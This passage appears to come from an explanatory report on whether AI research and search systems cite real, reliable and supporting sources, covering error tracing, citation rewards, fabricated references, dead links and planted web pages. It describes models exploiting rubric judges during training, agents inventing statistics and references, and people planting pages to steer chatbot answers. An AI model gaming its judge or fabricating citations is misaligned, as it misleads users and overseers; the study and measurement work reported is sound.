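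To find out where such mistakes begin, Hirsch and colleagues tested each agent against its own inputs. For each sentence, a language model searched those inputs for supporting text and sorted any mistake into one of four types:

- **Hallucination:** the inputs do not fully support the sentence.
- **Uncited input reliance:** they do, but only with the help of text that had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** the supporting text had a citation, and the agent dropped it.
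- **Insufficient citations:** the sentence has citations, but lacks one that it needs.

The study covered the three open-source systems ranked highest on a common test of deep research, using 20 questions and up to ten sentences per agent for each question. To trace errors in a final report, the software started with sentences whose citations did not support them. It tested the orchestrator first and moved back to an earlier agent only if the orchestrator's sentence matched its inputs.

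| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in extracts from pages | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
| Mistakes in search summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Mistakes in researchers' notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Mistakes by the orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Citation recall of the final report | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Final-report errors traced to the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |

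(In MS-Agent, a separate reporter agent drafts the chapters. It made mistakes in 61.6% of its sentences and accounts for the rest of that system's final errors.)

Agents did best when they worked from one page at a time. AI-Q's search summaries, which combine several pages, had far more mistakes than the single-page summaries in the other two systems. The strength of the model probably matters too. TrajectoryKit runs a small open model at every stage, and 95% of the errors in its reports were hallucinations, often a precise but invented statistic attached to a real source. In AI-Q, where a stronger model writes the report, about 31% of the errors were hallucinations, and most of the rest were citation mistakes. The study did not test different models within the same system, so it can't separate the effect of the model from that of the design.

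AI-Q's orchestrator had a much lower error rate than its researchers but accounted for most of the errors in the final report. One reason is that much of what the researchers write never reaches the report. Another is that the tracing method works backward and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator. The 84.7% therefore reflects where the last mistake happened, and fixing the orchestrator would expose some earlier ones. The labels are also approximate. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, the automatic verdict matched the human one 76% of the time.

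Two simple changes to AI-Q each raised citation recall from about 65% to 70% in a test on 50 questions, with no loss in report quality. One instructed the orchestrator, "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." The other replaced the researchers' notes with extracts from the pages they cited, which brings the system closer to choosing passages first. Precision rose from 88% to 91% with the instruction and to 94% with the extracts. The standard errors on recall were three to four points, so the size of the recall gain is uncertain, but both changes are easy to try.

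### What a training reward pays for

Developers often train research agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, software gives each attempt a score called a reward, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. What the model learns about citations depends on what earns the reward.

The simplest reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Suppose a question asks for a novelist who was born in a port city, studied medicine and won a certain prize in the 1950s. An agent could find a list of prizewinners, guess the right name and receive the full reward without checking the novelist's birthplace or education. Zhang, Lv and colleagues warn in *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) that such rewards reinforce shortcuts and lucky hallucinations.

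Simple software can check a citation's format, so it is easy to reward a model for well-formed citations during training. But a correctly formatted citation can point to an irrelevant page.

Paying for supporting citations requires something that can read. Zhang and colleagues had a language model break each training question into its separate clues. A second model, the judge, then checked whether the agent's answer named every person or thing the clues referred to, whether the cited pages supported each clue, and whether the supported clues connected to the final answer. The share of clues that passed became part of the reward:

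*R* = 0.7 × *C* + 0.3 × *C* × *S*

*C* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *S* is the share of clues that passed, divided by the highest share among the attempts at the same question. A correct answer with no supporting citations scores 0.7, and a wrong answer scores 0 no matter how good its citations are.

On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts, the larger of the two models scored 20.5% before reinforcement learning, 18.9% after training on correct answers alone, and 24.8% after training with the combined reward. (These scores used the longer of two limits on how much text the model could handle.) Rewarding evidence therefore seems to have also made the agent better at finding answers.

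The judge read all the cited pages together, so the reward did not depend on whether each citation appeared next to the statement it supported. An extra citation could raise the score and would not normally lower it, so the researchers counted at most 20 web addresses per answer to keep the agent from citing huge numbers of pages. The reward also did not measure whether the pages were reliable. Whether this kind of training makes citations faithful is a separate question.

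Many developers combine several rewards. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives a weight of 0.5 to a list of criteria for the report's content, 0.2 to the output's format, 0.2 to citation quality and 0.1 to sufficient use of search. A report with worthless citations could still score 0.8 out of 1, though the content criteria may catch some of the problems.

A judge can also be fooled. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes how models tend to exploit the reward as training continues, and recommends using fixed rules instead of a model's judgment where possible. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) detects the problem by having three stronger models grade the same answers by the same criteria, counting a criterion as met only if all three agree. If the training judge's scores rise and the panel's do not, the model has probably learned to get higher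 scores from its judge without giving better answers.

### What people's votes pay for

Developers can also reward answers that people like. The raters whose preferences helped train GopherCite were told to check the quotations, but ordinary users who vote on answers are not.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on a public website over seven weeks. Visitors asked whatever they liked, saw answers from two anonymous models with web search, and could vote for the better one. Answers with more citations tended to win.

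The researchers used a language model to check whether each cited page in about 800 conversations supported the claim beside it. In their statistical model of votes, the coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. This means an answer with a one-unit lead in either kind, on a normalized scale, would win about 57% of votes against an otherwise equal rival. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

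The irrelevant citations were often plausible. Some pages covered a related topic and others differed only subtly from the claim, so a voter could easily have missed the problem. The results are also correlations. Longer answers won more votes and have room for more citations, so length may explain part of the pattern. Models that reasoned before answering did well although they cited fewer sources than comparable models, so adding citations is not the only way to win votes.

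In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) studied which sentences people want a citation for. They showed 402 people pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and asked which sentence in each pair needed a citation more. Removing broken sentences left 2,596 pairs. People most consistently chose medical statements. The best of eleven models agreed with them 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most models picked sentences with numbers or people's names less often than people did. They picked sentences that Wikipedia editors had tagged "citation needed" more often than people did, perhaps because that tag was so common in their training data.

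The researchers then trained five models on half of the pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the choice people preferred more likely and the rejected one less likely. Agreement rose by 9% to 12% in relative terms for three models (from about 50% to 56% for the smallest model) and fell slightly for the other two. Only one person judged each pair, so it is unclear how often people agree with each other or how much better a model could do. The researchers also did not check whether the sources supported the sentences, so a model trained this way could learn to put citations where readers want them but still cite the wrong pages.

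Votes like those in Search Arena could have a worse effect. Suppose a developer trains a reward model to predict them, then trains a search product to score well with it. If irrelevant citations raise the predicted vote about as much as supporting ones, this training does little to make the product find a page that supports the claim, which takes more work than attaching one on the same topic. Its answers would look more verifiable without becoming so, and user ratings would probably improve. Neither study tested this, and it depends on whether citations influence how people vote. But Miroyan and colleagues propose training reward models on their data, possibly combined with objective measures such as whether citations match the claims they are attached to.

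Those measures need to include citation precision as well as recall. If a model adds ten irrelevant citations to an answer with five supporting ones, recall stays the same and voters may like the answer better, but precision falls from 100% to 33%.

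## Checking that the source is real and reliable

A citation is good evidence for a statement only if its source exists and is reliable. Software can do much of the work of checking that a source exists by looking it up. Judging whether the source is reliable takes some knowledge of who published it and why, which a lookup does not provide.

### Looking a reference up

Most journal articles have a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that leads to the article's current web address. Many medical articles also have a number in PubMed, the US government's index of medical research. A lookup has three steps:

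1. Open the link, or look up the identifier, to see whether it leads anywhere.
2. Compare the title, authors, journal and year with those in the registry's record.
3. If the reference has no identifier, or the identifier fails, search for the title in several indexes.

The second step matters because a reference can include a working identifier that belongs to a different source. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gave the exact title of a published heart study with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. A program that checked only whether the number matched a PubMed record would have accepted the reference.

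Title searches should allow for small differences, so that a real paper isn't rejected over a missing accent. Topaz and colleagues used software to score how similar each title was to indexed titles, and kept those that scored at least 0.90 out of 1. They then reviewed every candidate by hand, because two different papers can have nearly the same title.

| What the lookup finds | What it probably means | What to do |
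|---|---|---|
| The identifier leads to a work whose details match | The work exists | Go on to check whether it is reliable and supports the statement |
| The title is real, but the authors, year or identifier are wrong | The model filled in details it did not know | Replace them with the registry's details |
| The identifier leads to a different work, and no index has the title | The reference is fabricated | Have a person confirm this, then remove it |
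| Nothing turns up | The work is fabricated, or it is real but misspelled or missing from the indexes | Treat it as unresolved and have a person search |

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) used software to check references in 17,842 papers from three conferences on language technology. The check covered references to papers from those conferences or from arXiv, a website where researchers post their papers. In 2,950 of the papers, the software failed to find at least one cited work. A search by hand confirmed a nonexistent work in only 295 of these papers, or one in ten. Most of the other failures occurred because the software misread the PDF or matched titles too strictly.

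The researchers confirmed a fabrication in 5% of papers where the software had failed to find just one reference, but in 77% of papers where it had failed to find four or more. This is presumably because misreadings rarely occur four times in the same reference list.

Ready-made checkers also raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five of them on 104 references they had already checked by hand. Thirty-three of the references had problems, ranging from wrong authors to works that nobody could find.

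| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged half of the sound references. In a list of 100 references with one bad entry, a tool with those rates would probably flag the bad entry and about 50 others. Somebody would then have to check them all, so the tool would only halve the work. A system that shows such results to readers should label them "not found" and reserve "fabricated" for cases that a person has confirmed.

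### References from models that do not search

Topaz and colleagues also measured how often models fabricate references when they answer closed-book, without web search. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked 26 models to supply it in full, with an identifier. Eight developers released the models between March 2023 and May 2026.

Of 24,518 answers, 55.4% gave a title that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. Another 30.9% named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, and 12.0% named a real paper without a correct identifier. The models declined to answer in the remaining 1.7%.

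The 55.4% figure applies to this mix of models, which included small open ones as well as flagship products. Ministral 3B, one of the smallest, fabricated 98.4% of its references. The five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of theirs. GPT-4o, from 2024, named a real paper with a correct identifier in 47% of its answers, while the newer GPT-5.5 did so in 76%. Newer models may do better partly because their training data includes more recent papers.

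Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it did supply were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never declined and fabricated 13.0%, so a reference from a model with a lower overall rate is not necessarily more likely to be real. Declining is still the right response when a model does not know of a suitable paper, but 24 of the 26 models rarely or never declined.

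Even when the paper was real, the list of authors was wrong almost half the time, usually because the model named the first author correctly and made up the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers about equally often (78% and 77% of answers), but Opus named the authors correctly for 79% of these papers and Sonnet for 29%. Across all 26 models, 14.9% of answers were right in every detail, and the best model got 54.6% right. Wrong author lists are easy to fix, because software can copy the authors from the right record once it has found it.

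A list of known fabrications would help less. Fifty of the 69 passages had been published with a fabricated reference, and the researchers tested whether models would produce the same ones again. The models almost never did, and when they fabricated a reference, it was generally a new one.

Those 50 passages may also have made the test harder than everyday use, because if a printed reference was fabricated, there may be no well-known paper that fits the passage. The instructions also asked for a complete reference, which might push a model to fill gaps it would otherwise leave. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary questions will produce fabricated references, but they are good evidence that references written from memory need to be looked up.

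### Links from systems that search

A system that searches can still cite a page that does not exist if the model writes web addresses itself instead of choosing among numbered passages. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested how often the addresses work.

Their software tried to open each address. If the page failed to load, the software looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If it found one, the page must once have existed, and the researchers called it stale. Otherwise, they counted the page as invented.

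They first applied this test to ten systems, which had answered research questions in English and Chinese. These systems are now at least a year old. The table shows five of them.

| System | Addresses | Dead, no archived copy | Dead, archived copy exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
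| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The two kinds of dead link need different fixes. Stale links suggest that the system retrieved pages from an out-of-date index, so the builder needs to update the index or check links just before delivering the answer. Invented links suggest that the model is writing addresses that its search never returned. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's research agent invented fewer links because its developers restrict it to pages it has visited, though they could not confirm this from outside the company.

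The two research agents had a pooled invention rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary search systems. This is weak evidence about research agents in general, because almost three quarters of the agents' links came from Gemini. OpenAI's agent did better than most of the ordinary systems.

Rao and colleagues call their rates of invented links lower bounds, but the true rates could be lower. They acknowledge that the Wayback Machine has not saved every page, and their method counts a real page as invented if the archive missed it. They argue that other choices, such as leaving out pages that block automated visitors, lower the rates by more than this error raises them. But they also report that 99.7% of those blocked pages were live, so leaving them out can't have hidden many invented links.

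A second test checked 168,021 links that three later models gave when answering experts' questions in 32 fields. About 8% of the links were dead, ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst in healthcare and medicine, where 17.4% of its links failed. Citing more pages did not make each link more reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about 11 links per question, of which 4.2% were dead, while GPT-5.1 gave about 46, of which 8.5% were dead.

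These percentages are not comparable with the 55.4% for closed-book references, because that figure covers whole references to biomedical papers and these cover web addresses on all kinds of subjects. A working address is also weaker evidence than a matching record, because the page may have nothing to do with the claim.

Dead links are comparatively easy to remove. Rao and colleagues released a short program, urlhealth, that runs both of their checks, and let three models call it while they answered. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. (Rao and colleagues also report that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links were probably invented, which does not fit with the 0.6%, but the drop is large on either figure.) The smaller GPT-5 nano also called the program but kept proposing addresses that the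 program had already flagged, sometimes through 14 rounds of correction.

The program could not classify 10% to 20% of links, often because the site had a paywall or blocked automated visitors. When the researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked. Deleting every unclassified link would therefore remove many good sources, including journal articles.

The link-checking program doesn't examine the content of pages, so a model that has to replace a dead link can pass the check with any live page, relevant or not. A system that repairs links this way has to test again whether the new page supports the statement.

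### What reaches print

Authors, reviewers and editors all have a chance to catch a fabricated reference before publication. Two large studies of how many fabricated references are published anyway reached very different totals.

Topaz and colleagues published *Fabricated citations* in *The Lancet* in 2026. According to Badalova and Mayr, it covered about 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Software compared each reference that had a DOI or PubMed number with the registry's record. The team treated a reference as suspect if it did not match the record and its title was missing from the major databases, then screened out false alarms. This left 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of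 the 30 references were fabricated.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from the archives arXiv, bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (mostly social science and law) and PubMed Central (published biomedical articles). Before 2023, a fairly stable share of titles failed to match because of typing errors or obscure sources. The researchers treated that share as normal and attributed the increase since then to language models, without trying to decide which individual references were fabricated.

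By August 2025 the increase had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 fabricated references in the four archives in 2025.

The number of archives each study covered explains only part of the gap between the totals. Both drew on PubMed Central, where the *Lancet* team found 4,046 fabricated references in more than three years and Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 for August 2025 alone. The *Lancet* method cannot detect fabricated references that have no identifier and counts only those that failed several checks, so its total is close to a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' method needs no identifier, but anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022, such as chatbots rewording the titles of real papers, can raise its estimate. They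 consider their figure conservative because they allowed small errors in titles. They also found more unmatched references in papers whose abstracts showed signs of AI writing, which supports their explanation.

Neither study shows that a language model wrote any particular reference. The *Lancet* team mentions other possible causes, including deliberate manipulation and paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers).

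Zhao and colleagues found that many papers contain a small proportion of fabricated references among real ones, which makes the problem harder to deal with than if a few careless authors caused most of it. Reviewers rarely notice the fabricated references. The researchers estimate that arXiv's moderators missed 78.8% of the nonexistent references in papers submitted there, and that 85.3% of those in a set of bioRxiv papers were still there when journals published the papers. Even specialists in language technology miss them. Sakai and colleagues found 20 affected papers at the three conferences in 2024 and 275 in 2025.

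A fabricated reference that has been published can mislead later lookups. Sakai and colleagues point out that an author may copy one from Google Scholar or a reference manager without having used a chatbot. When Zhao and colleagues could not find a work elsewhere, they accepted it as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title. This rule is sensible for old books that no index covers, but a fabricated title would also pass if enough authors had copied it. It is safer to require a record of the work itself from its publisher or a library.

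### Cases that do not exist, and cases that do

Courts have kept the most public record of fabricated references. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that courts around the world have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI. The figure comes from a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris. Most of the decisions concern people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

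By late November 2026 the database held 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the decline, and does not think there are many such cases, all things considered. The database depends on a court noticing the error and writing about it, which is more likely when a cited case doesn't exist than when a lawyer has misdescribed a real one.

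Penalties for false citations can be serious. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge barred a California attorney from representing the plaintiffs and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in the other side's legal costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. Three filings had relied on "inaccurate and fictitious" citations and holdings. A holding is what a court decided, so the errors concerned what courts had decided as well as whether the cases existed.

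Hicks writes for the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that runs CourtListener, a free collection of court records. CourtListener's Citation Lookup tool opens the case that a citation points to, and a version for developers checks every citation in a brief against more than 18 million and flags those it can't find. This catches an invented case unless its citation has the volume and page number of a real one. The tool then opens the real case, and the reader has to notice that the names differ.

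Confirming that a cited case exists does not show that it says what the citing text claims. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a recent Delaware dispute in which a lawyer removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations in a brief but left the false statements of law in place. This made the error harder to find, because software can search an opinion for a quoted sentence but not for a paraphrase.

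A lookup also doesn't show whether a higher court has overturned a decision. Lawyers check this with a citator, a tool that tracks how later courts have treated each case. Commercial citators require a subscription, and the Free Law Project is still building a free one. Hicks adds that a brief in which every case is real and correctly described can still concede a point that the client did not need to give up, and no check of sources will catch that mistake.

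### When the source is not worth believing

Unlike an overturned court decision, many web pages never had any authority, and publishing one takes very little effort. In early 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain posted an article on his personal website about which technology journalists were best at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. The trick took about 20 minutes, according to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking to anyone who asked, as Germain explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

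An answer that names Germain as the champion and cites his page is fully supported but false. The trick worked partly because nobody else had written about the subject, so no other page contradicted his. Business Insider reporter Katie Notopoulos then published an article that ranked herself first, but the AI system still named Germain. He suspects that by then more pages mentioned his claim, including his own BBC article, which explained that it was false. If he is right, the system counted an article debunking the claim as support for it. Counting the pages that mention a claim is therefore a poor test of whether it is true. A builder needs to know whether each page agrees with the claim and whether its author had any independent information.

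Companies have more to gain from this than a reporter does. Germain found that some AI answers about a medical product drew on a fake study that the company behind the product had put online, and that some answers about personal finance drew on sponsored articles. He also cites a study that asked ChatGPT for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a post in which a company had ranked itself first.

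A list of search results shows who owns each page, so readers may well discount a company's praise of itself. A written answer cites the same page with only a small number at the end of a confident sentence. Developers can restore some of the missing information by showing the publisher's name beside the claim and, for a product recommendation, whether the publisher sells the product.

When people ask a chatbot where to shop, an unreliable source may also be trying to take their money. In September 2026, Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands and collected 6,795 answers. Podqi sells protection against counterfeiters, so it benefits when people worry about fake shops. It counted sites as risky if they impersonated a brand, seemed to sell counterfeits or used an abandoned address.

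*AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it.

*ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026), in Russian, gives the fullest account of the test's details and limits. Risky sites appeared most often in answers to questions about regional shops and international delivery, at 16%. Sometimes the chatbot made up a regional shop for a brand that had none. In one answer Perplexity called an unrelated site the official Stüssy store and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. The overall rate fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds of testing in the same month. Podqi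 wrote the questions itself, so the results do not show how many real shoppers saw these links or lost money.

Other companies that sell or provide protection from fraud report similar problems. In Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, the security firm asked four chatbots for the login pages of large banks and shops and found malicious links in 1.7% of the answers. Android Authority reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver found copies of the shoe shop Russell & Bromley's website in ChatGPT's shopping results. Scammers had taken advantage of the fact that the chain no longer operated as an independent retailer.

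A link check doesn't catch a fake shop, because the page opens normally. If the page is labeled as the official store, it also supports an answer that calls it official. The abandoned addresses show that a correct result can go out of date. A link that is dead when the system delivers its answer may open a scam a month later, after somebody else has registered the address. A system that stores its answers therefore needs to recheck the links and treat a dead link that starts working again with as much suspicion as one that stops working.

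For some questions, a developer can avoid the open web. A shopping assistant could take official addresses from a list that the brands have confirmed. Hicks describes a connector that lets AI assistants search CourtListener's records, so that they look up real cases instead of recalling them. Using a fixed collection makes it much harder for a stranger to plant a source, but the system can then answer only from what the collection contains, and someone has to keep it up to date. Even a collection of genuine court opinions includes some that later courts have overturned.

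When the open web is the only option, the risk depends on the question. Germain expects AI to do well on subjects such as Plato's main ideas, which many pages describe in the same way. He is more wary of product recommendations and recent or local news, and for health and money he advises finding the original source. A builder could apply this distinction automatically by requiring a second, independent source when a claim's only support comes from someone who stands to gain from it. That rule would have stopped the hot-dog title, but it would also hold back some true claims, since a small company's website may be the only source for its opening hours.

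## Measuring whether sources support the statements

A system can cite a genuine page from a reliable publisher that doesn't support its sentence. To measure how often this happens, evaluators compare the system's sentences with the cited pages and turn their judgments into a score. Liu and colleagues set out a procedure for this in 2023, and several later evaluations adapted it.

### Scoring one answer

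1. Split the answer into statements. Liu and colleagues treated each sentence as one statement.
2. Set aside statements that need no evidence. There are few of these, mainly remarks the system makes about itself and questions to the user, such as "Would you like to learn more?"
3. Judge each citation separately. It gives full support if the page supports everything in the statement, partial support if the page supports only some of it, and no support if the page supports none of it.
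4. If a statement has several citations, judge whether the pages together support everything in it.

The person judging applies the "according to" test each time. The verdicts then give three scores:

Recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ statements that need evidence

Precision = (*F* + *P*) ÷ *N*

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

*N* is the number of citations in the answer, *F* is the number that fully support their statements, and *P* is the number of partial citations that qualify. A partial citation qualifies only if no single citation fully supports the statement but all of the statement's citations together do.

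Suppose someone asks about a town's new tram and gets an answer with five sentences and six citations.

| Sentence | Cited pages | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tram opened in May 2021. | A council notice with the date (full) | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It has 14 stops and runs every ten minutes. | A map of the stops (partial) and a timetable (partial) | Yes, by both together | 2 of 2 |
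| It cost £90 million and opened a year late. | A news report with the cost but not the delay (partial) | No | 0 of 1 |
| Passengers may bring bicycles outside rush hour. | The operator's rules (full) and a page about another city's trams (none) | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Most residents want a second line. | None | No | None to count |

Recall is 3/5 (60%), precision is 4/6 (67%), and F1 is about 0.63. The news report would help a reader check the cost, but it gets no credit because the third sentence still lacks full support.

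Recall and precision are both needed because irrelevant citations lower only precision and missing ones lower only recall. An answer with one sentence fully supported by its citation and twenty uncited sentences would have perfect precision but a recall of about 5%. F1 combines the two scores and is low if either is low.

A system can still do well on all three by leaving things out. If the tram answer had stopped after its first sentence, it would have scored 100%. A builder needs a separate measure of how much the answer covers. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation backed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the essential facts for each question and counts how many the answer contains. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best system's answers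 fully covered only 39% of these facts in the fully manual scoring.

### Sentences, claims and whole answers

Liu and colleagues counted sentences because there is no clear linguistic definition of a single claim. Other evaluators split sentences into claims, which can change the score even when the answer and its sources stay the same. In the tram answer, the second sentence makes two claims (the stops and the frequency) and so does the third (the cost and the delay). The answer then has seven claims, five of them supported, so recall rises from 60% to 71%. The news report now fully supports one of the separate claims, which raises precision from 67% to 83% and F1 from 0.63 to 0.77.

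Splitting sentences into claims can also lower the score. Suppose the last sentence were "Most residents want a second line, which would cut traffic, create 300 jobs and pay for itself." It would contain four unsupported claims, and recall would fall to 5/10.

The strictest option is to pass an answer only if every statement in it is supported. Long answers will often fail this test even if most of their statements are supported. If each statement has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, about 36% of answers with 20 statements will pass (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

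Evaluators also have to decide which words a citation covers, since one at the end of a sentence might apply to the whole sentence or only its last clause. Scores from two studies are comparable only if their evaluators made these choices the same way.

### The 2023 audit

Liu and colleagues used their procedure to audit four search products in February and March 2023. They put 1,450 queries to each product, including old Google searches, Reddit users' requests for simple explanations, and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four people judged the answers. In a sample of 250 answers, each judged by three people, pairs of judges agreed more than 82% of the time.

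| Product | Recall | Precision | F1 from these averages | Usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 0.71 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 0.70 | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 0.71 | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 0.19 | 4.62 |

The averages were 51.5% for recall and 74.5% for precision. The top three products had almost the same F1, but Bing Chat's citations were more often right and covered fewer of its sentences. Recall also varied by type of question, averaging 63% for old Google searches that had a short answer on Wikipedia and 44% for the exam essays, probably because few web pages answer an essay question directly.

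The audit's most quoted finding is a correlation of −0.96 between precision and perceived usefulness, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. Liu and colleagues conclude that answers that seem more helpful often have less accurate citations. They don't give the number of data points, but the four pairs of averages in the table produce the same correlation. The correlation therefore compares four products and can't show whether the more useful answers from any one product had worse citations. The average usefulness ratings also differ by at most 0.28 points.

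Liu and colleagues' explanation is still plausible. Bing Chat tended to copy or closely paraphrase its sources, which makes citations accurate even when the copied text is irrelevant to the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied sentences about biological evolution. Worledge and colleagues later had GPT-4 rewrite the same quotations more and more freely, and their experiment is better evidence of this trade-off.

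### Letting software do the judging

Judging an answer with citations took about four minutes, so the whole audit took several hundred hours. A developer who wants to test every new version of a system can rarely spend that much time, and most evaluations now use an automatic judge.

One early kind of judge was an entailment model, which researchers train on pairs of texts to predict whether the first implies the second. Here, the first text is the cited passage and the second is the statement. ALCE, a 2023 benchmark by Tianyu Gao and colleagues, used such a model, as Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues note in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025). Even a judge that answers only yes or no can be used to identify useful partial citations. The software removes one citation at a time and checks whether the remaining passages still imply the statement. If they don't, the removed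 citation contributed to the support.

Developers now usually give a general-purpose language model written instructions for checking whether sources support statements. Thakur and colleagues compared one such model, GPT-4o, with NIST-trained human judges. The sentences and cited passages came from 45 systems that research teams had entered in TREC. For 22 questions, the human judges labeled 6,742 sentence-passage pairs without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts.

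| Judge | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 40.8% | 24.5% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.1% | 35.9% | 18.0% |

GPT-4o and the human judges gave the same label 56% of the time. Labels assigned at random in the same proportions would match about 34% of the time, so 56% is better than chance but not impressive. Recall depends only on whether support is full, and on that question the published figures imply agreement of about 74%. Most of the disagreement involves partial support, a label GPT-4o used much more often than people did.

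GPT-4o's typical mistakes included confusing similar terms, such as police and security specialists. It also rated sentences as fully supported when it had overlooked details at the end, or as partially supported because the passage was on the right theme. The human judges also made mistakes, mostly from careless reading. One passage gave the ages of Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas as 19 and 19, but a human judge found no support for the statement that both were 19. Sometimes a judge accepted a sentence that the passage did not support, possibly because the judge already believed it.

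To see who was right more often, a second person labeled 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the first human judge had disagreed. Among the pairs from the 22 questions, the new label matched GPT-4o's 51% of the time and the first judge's 31%. Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that language models can be a reliable alternative to people. The result does show that human labels are an unreliable standard, but it comes from one additional judge who saw only disputed pairs and still rejected GPT-4o's label about half the time. Another language model, Llama 3.1, agreed with GPT-4o far more often than the second judge did. The two models may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

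On 14 other questions, the human judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The label may have pointed them to sentences they would have missed, or they may have deferred to it. To measure how accurate a model judge is, builders should hide its labels from the people checking it.

Despite all this, GPT-4o ranked the 45 systems much as people did. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was above 0.79, which means that the two rankings put roughly nine out of ten pairs of systems in the same order. A small calculation shows how an unreliable judge can produce a good ranking. Suppose a judge passes 95% of supported statements and, by mistake, 20% of unsupported ones. If a share *x* of a system's statements have support, the judge will pass

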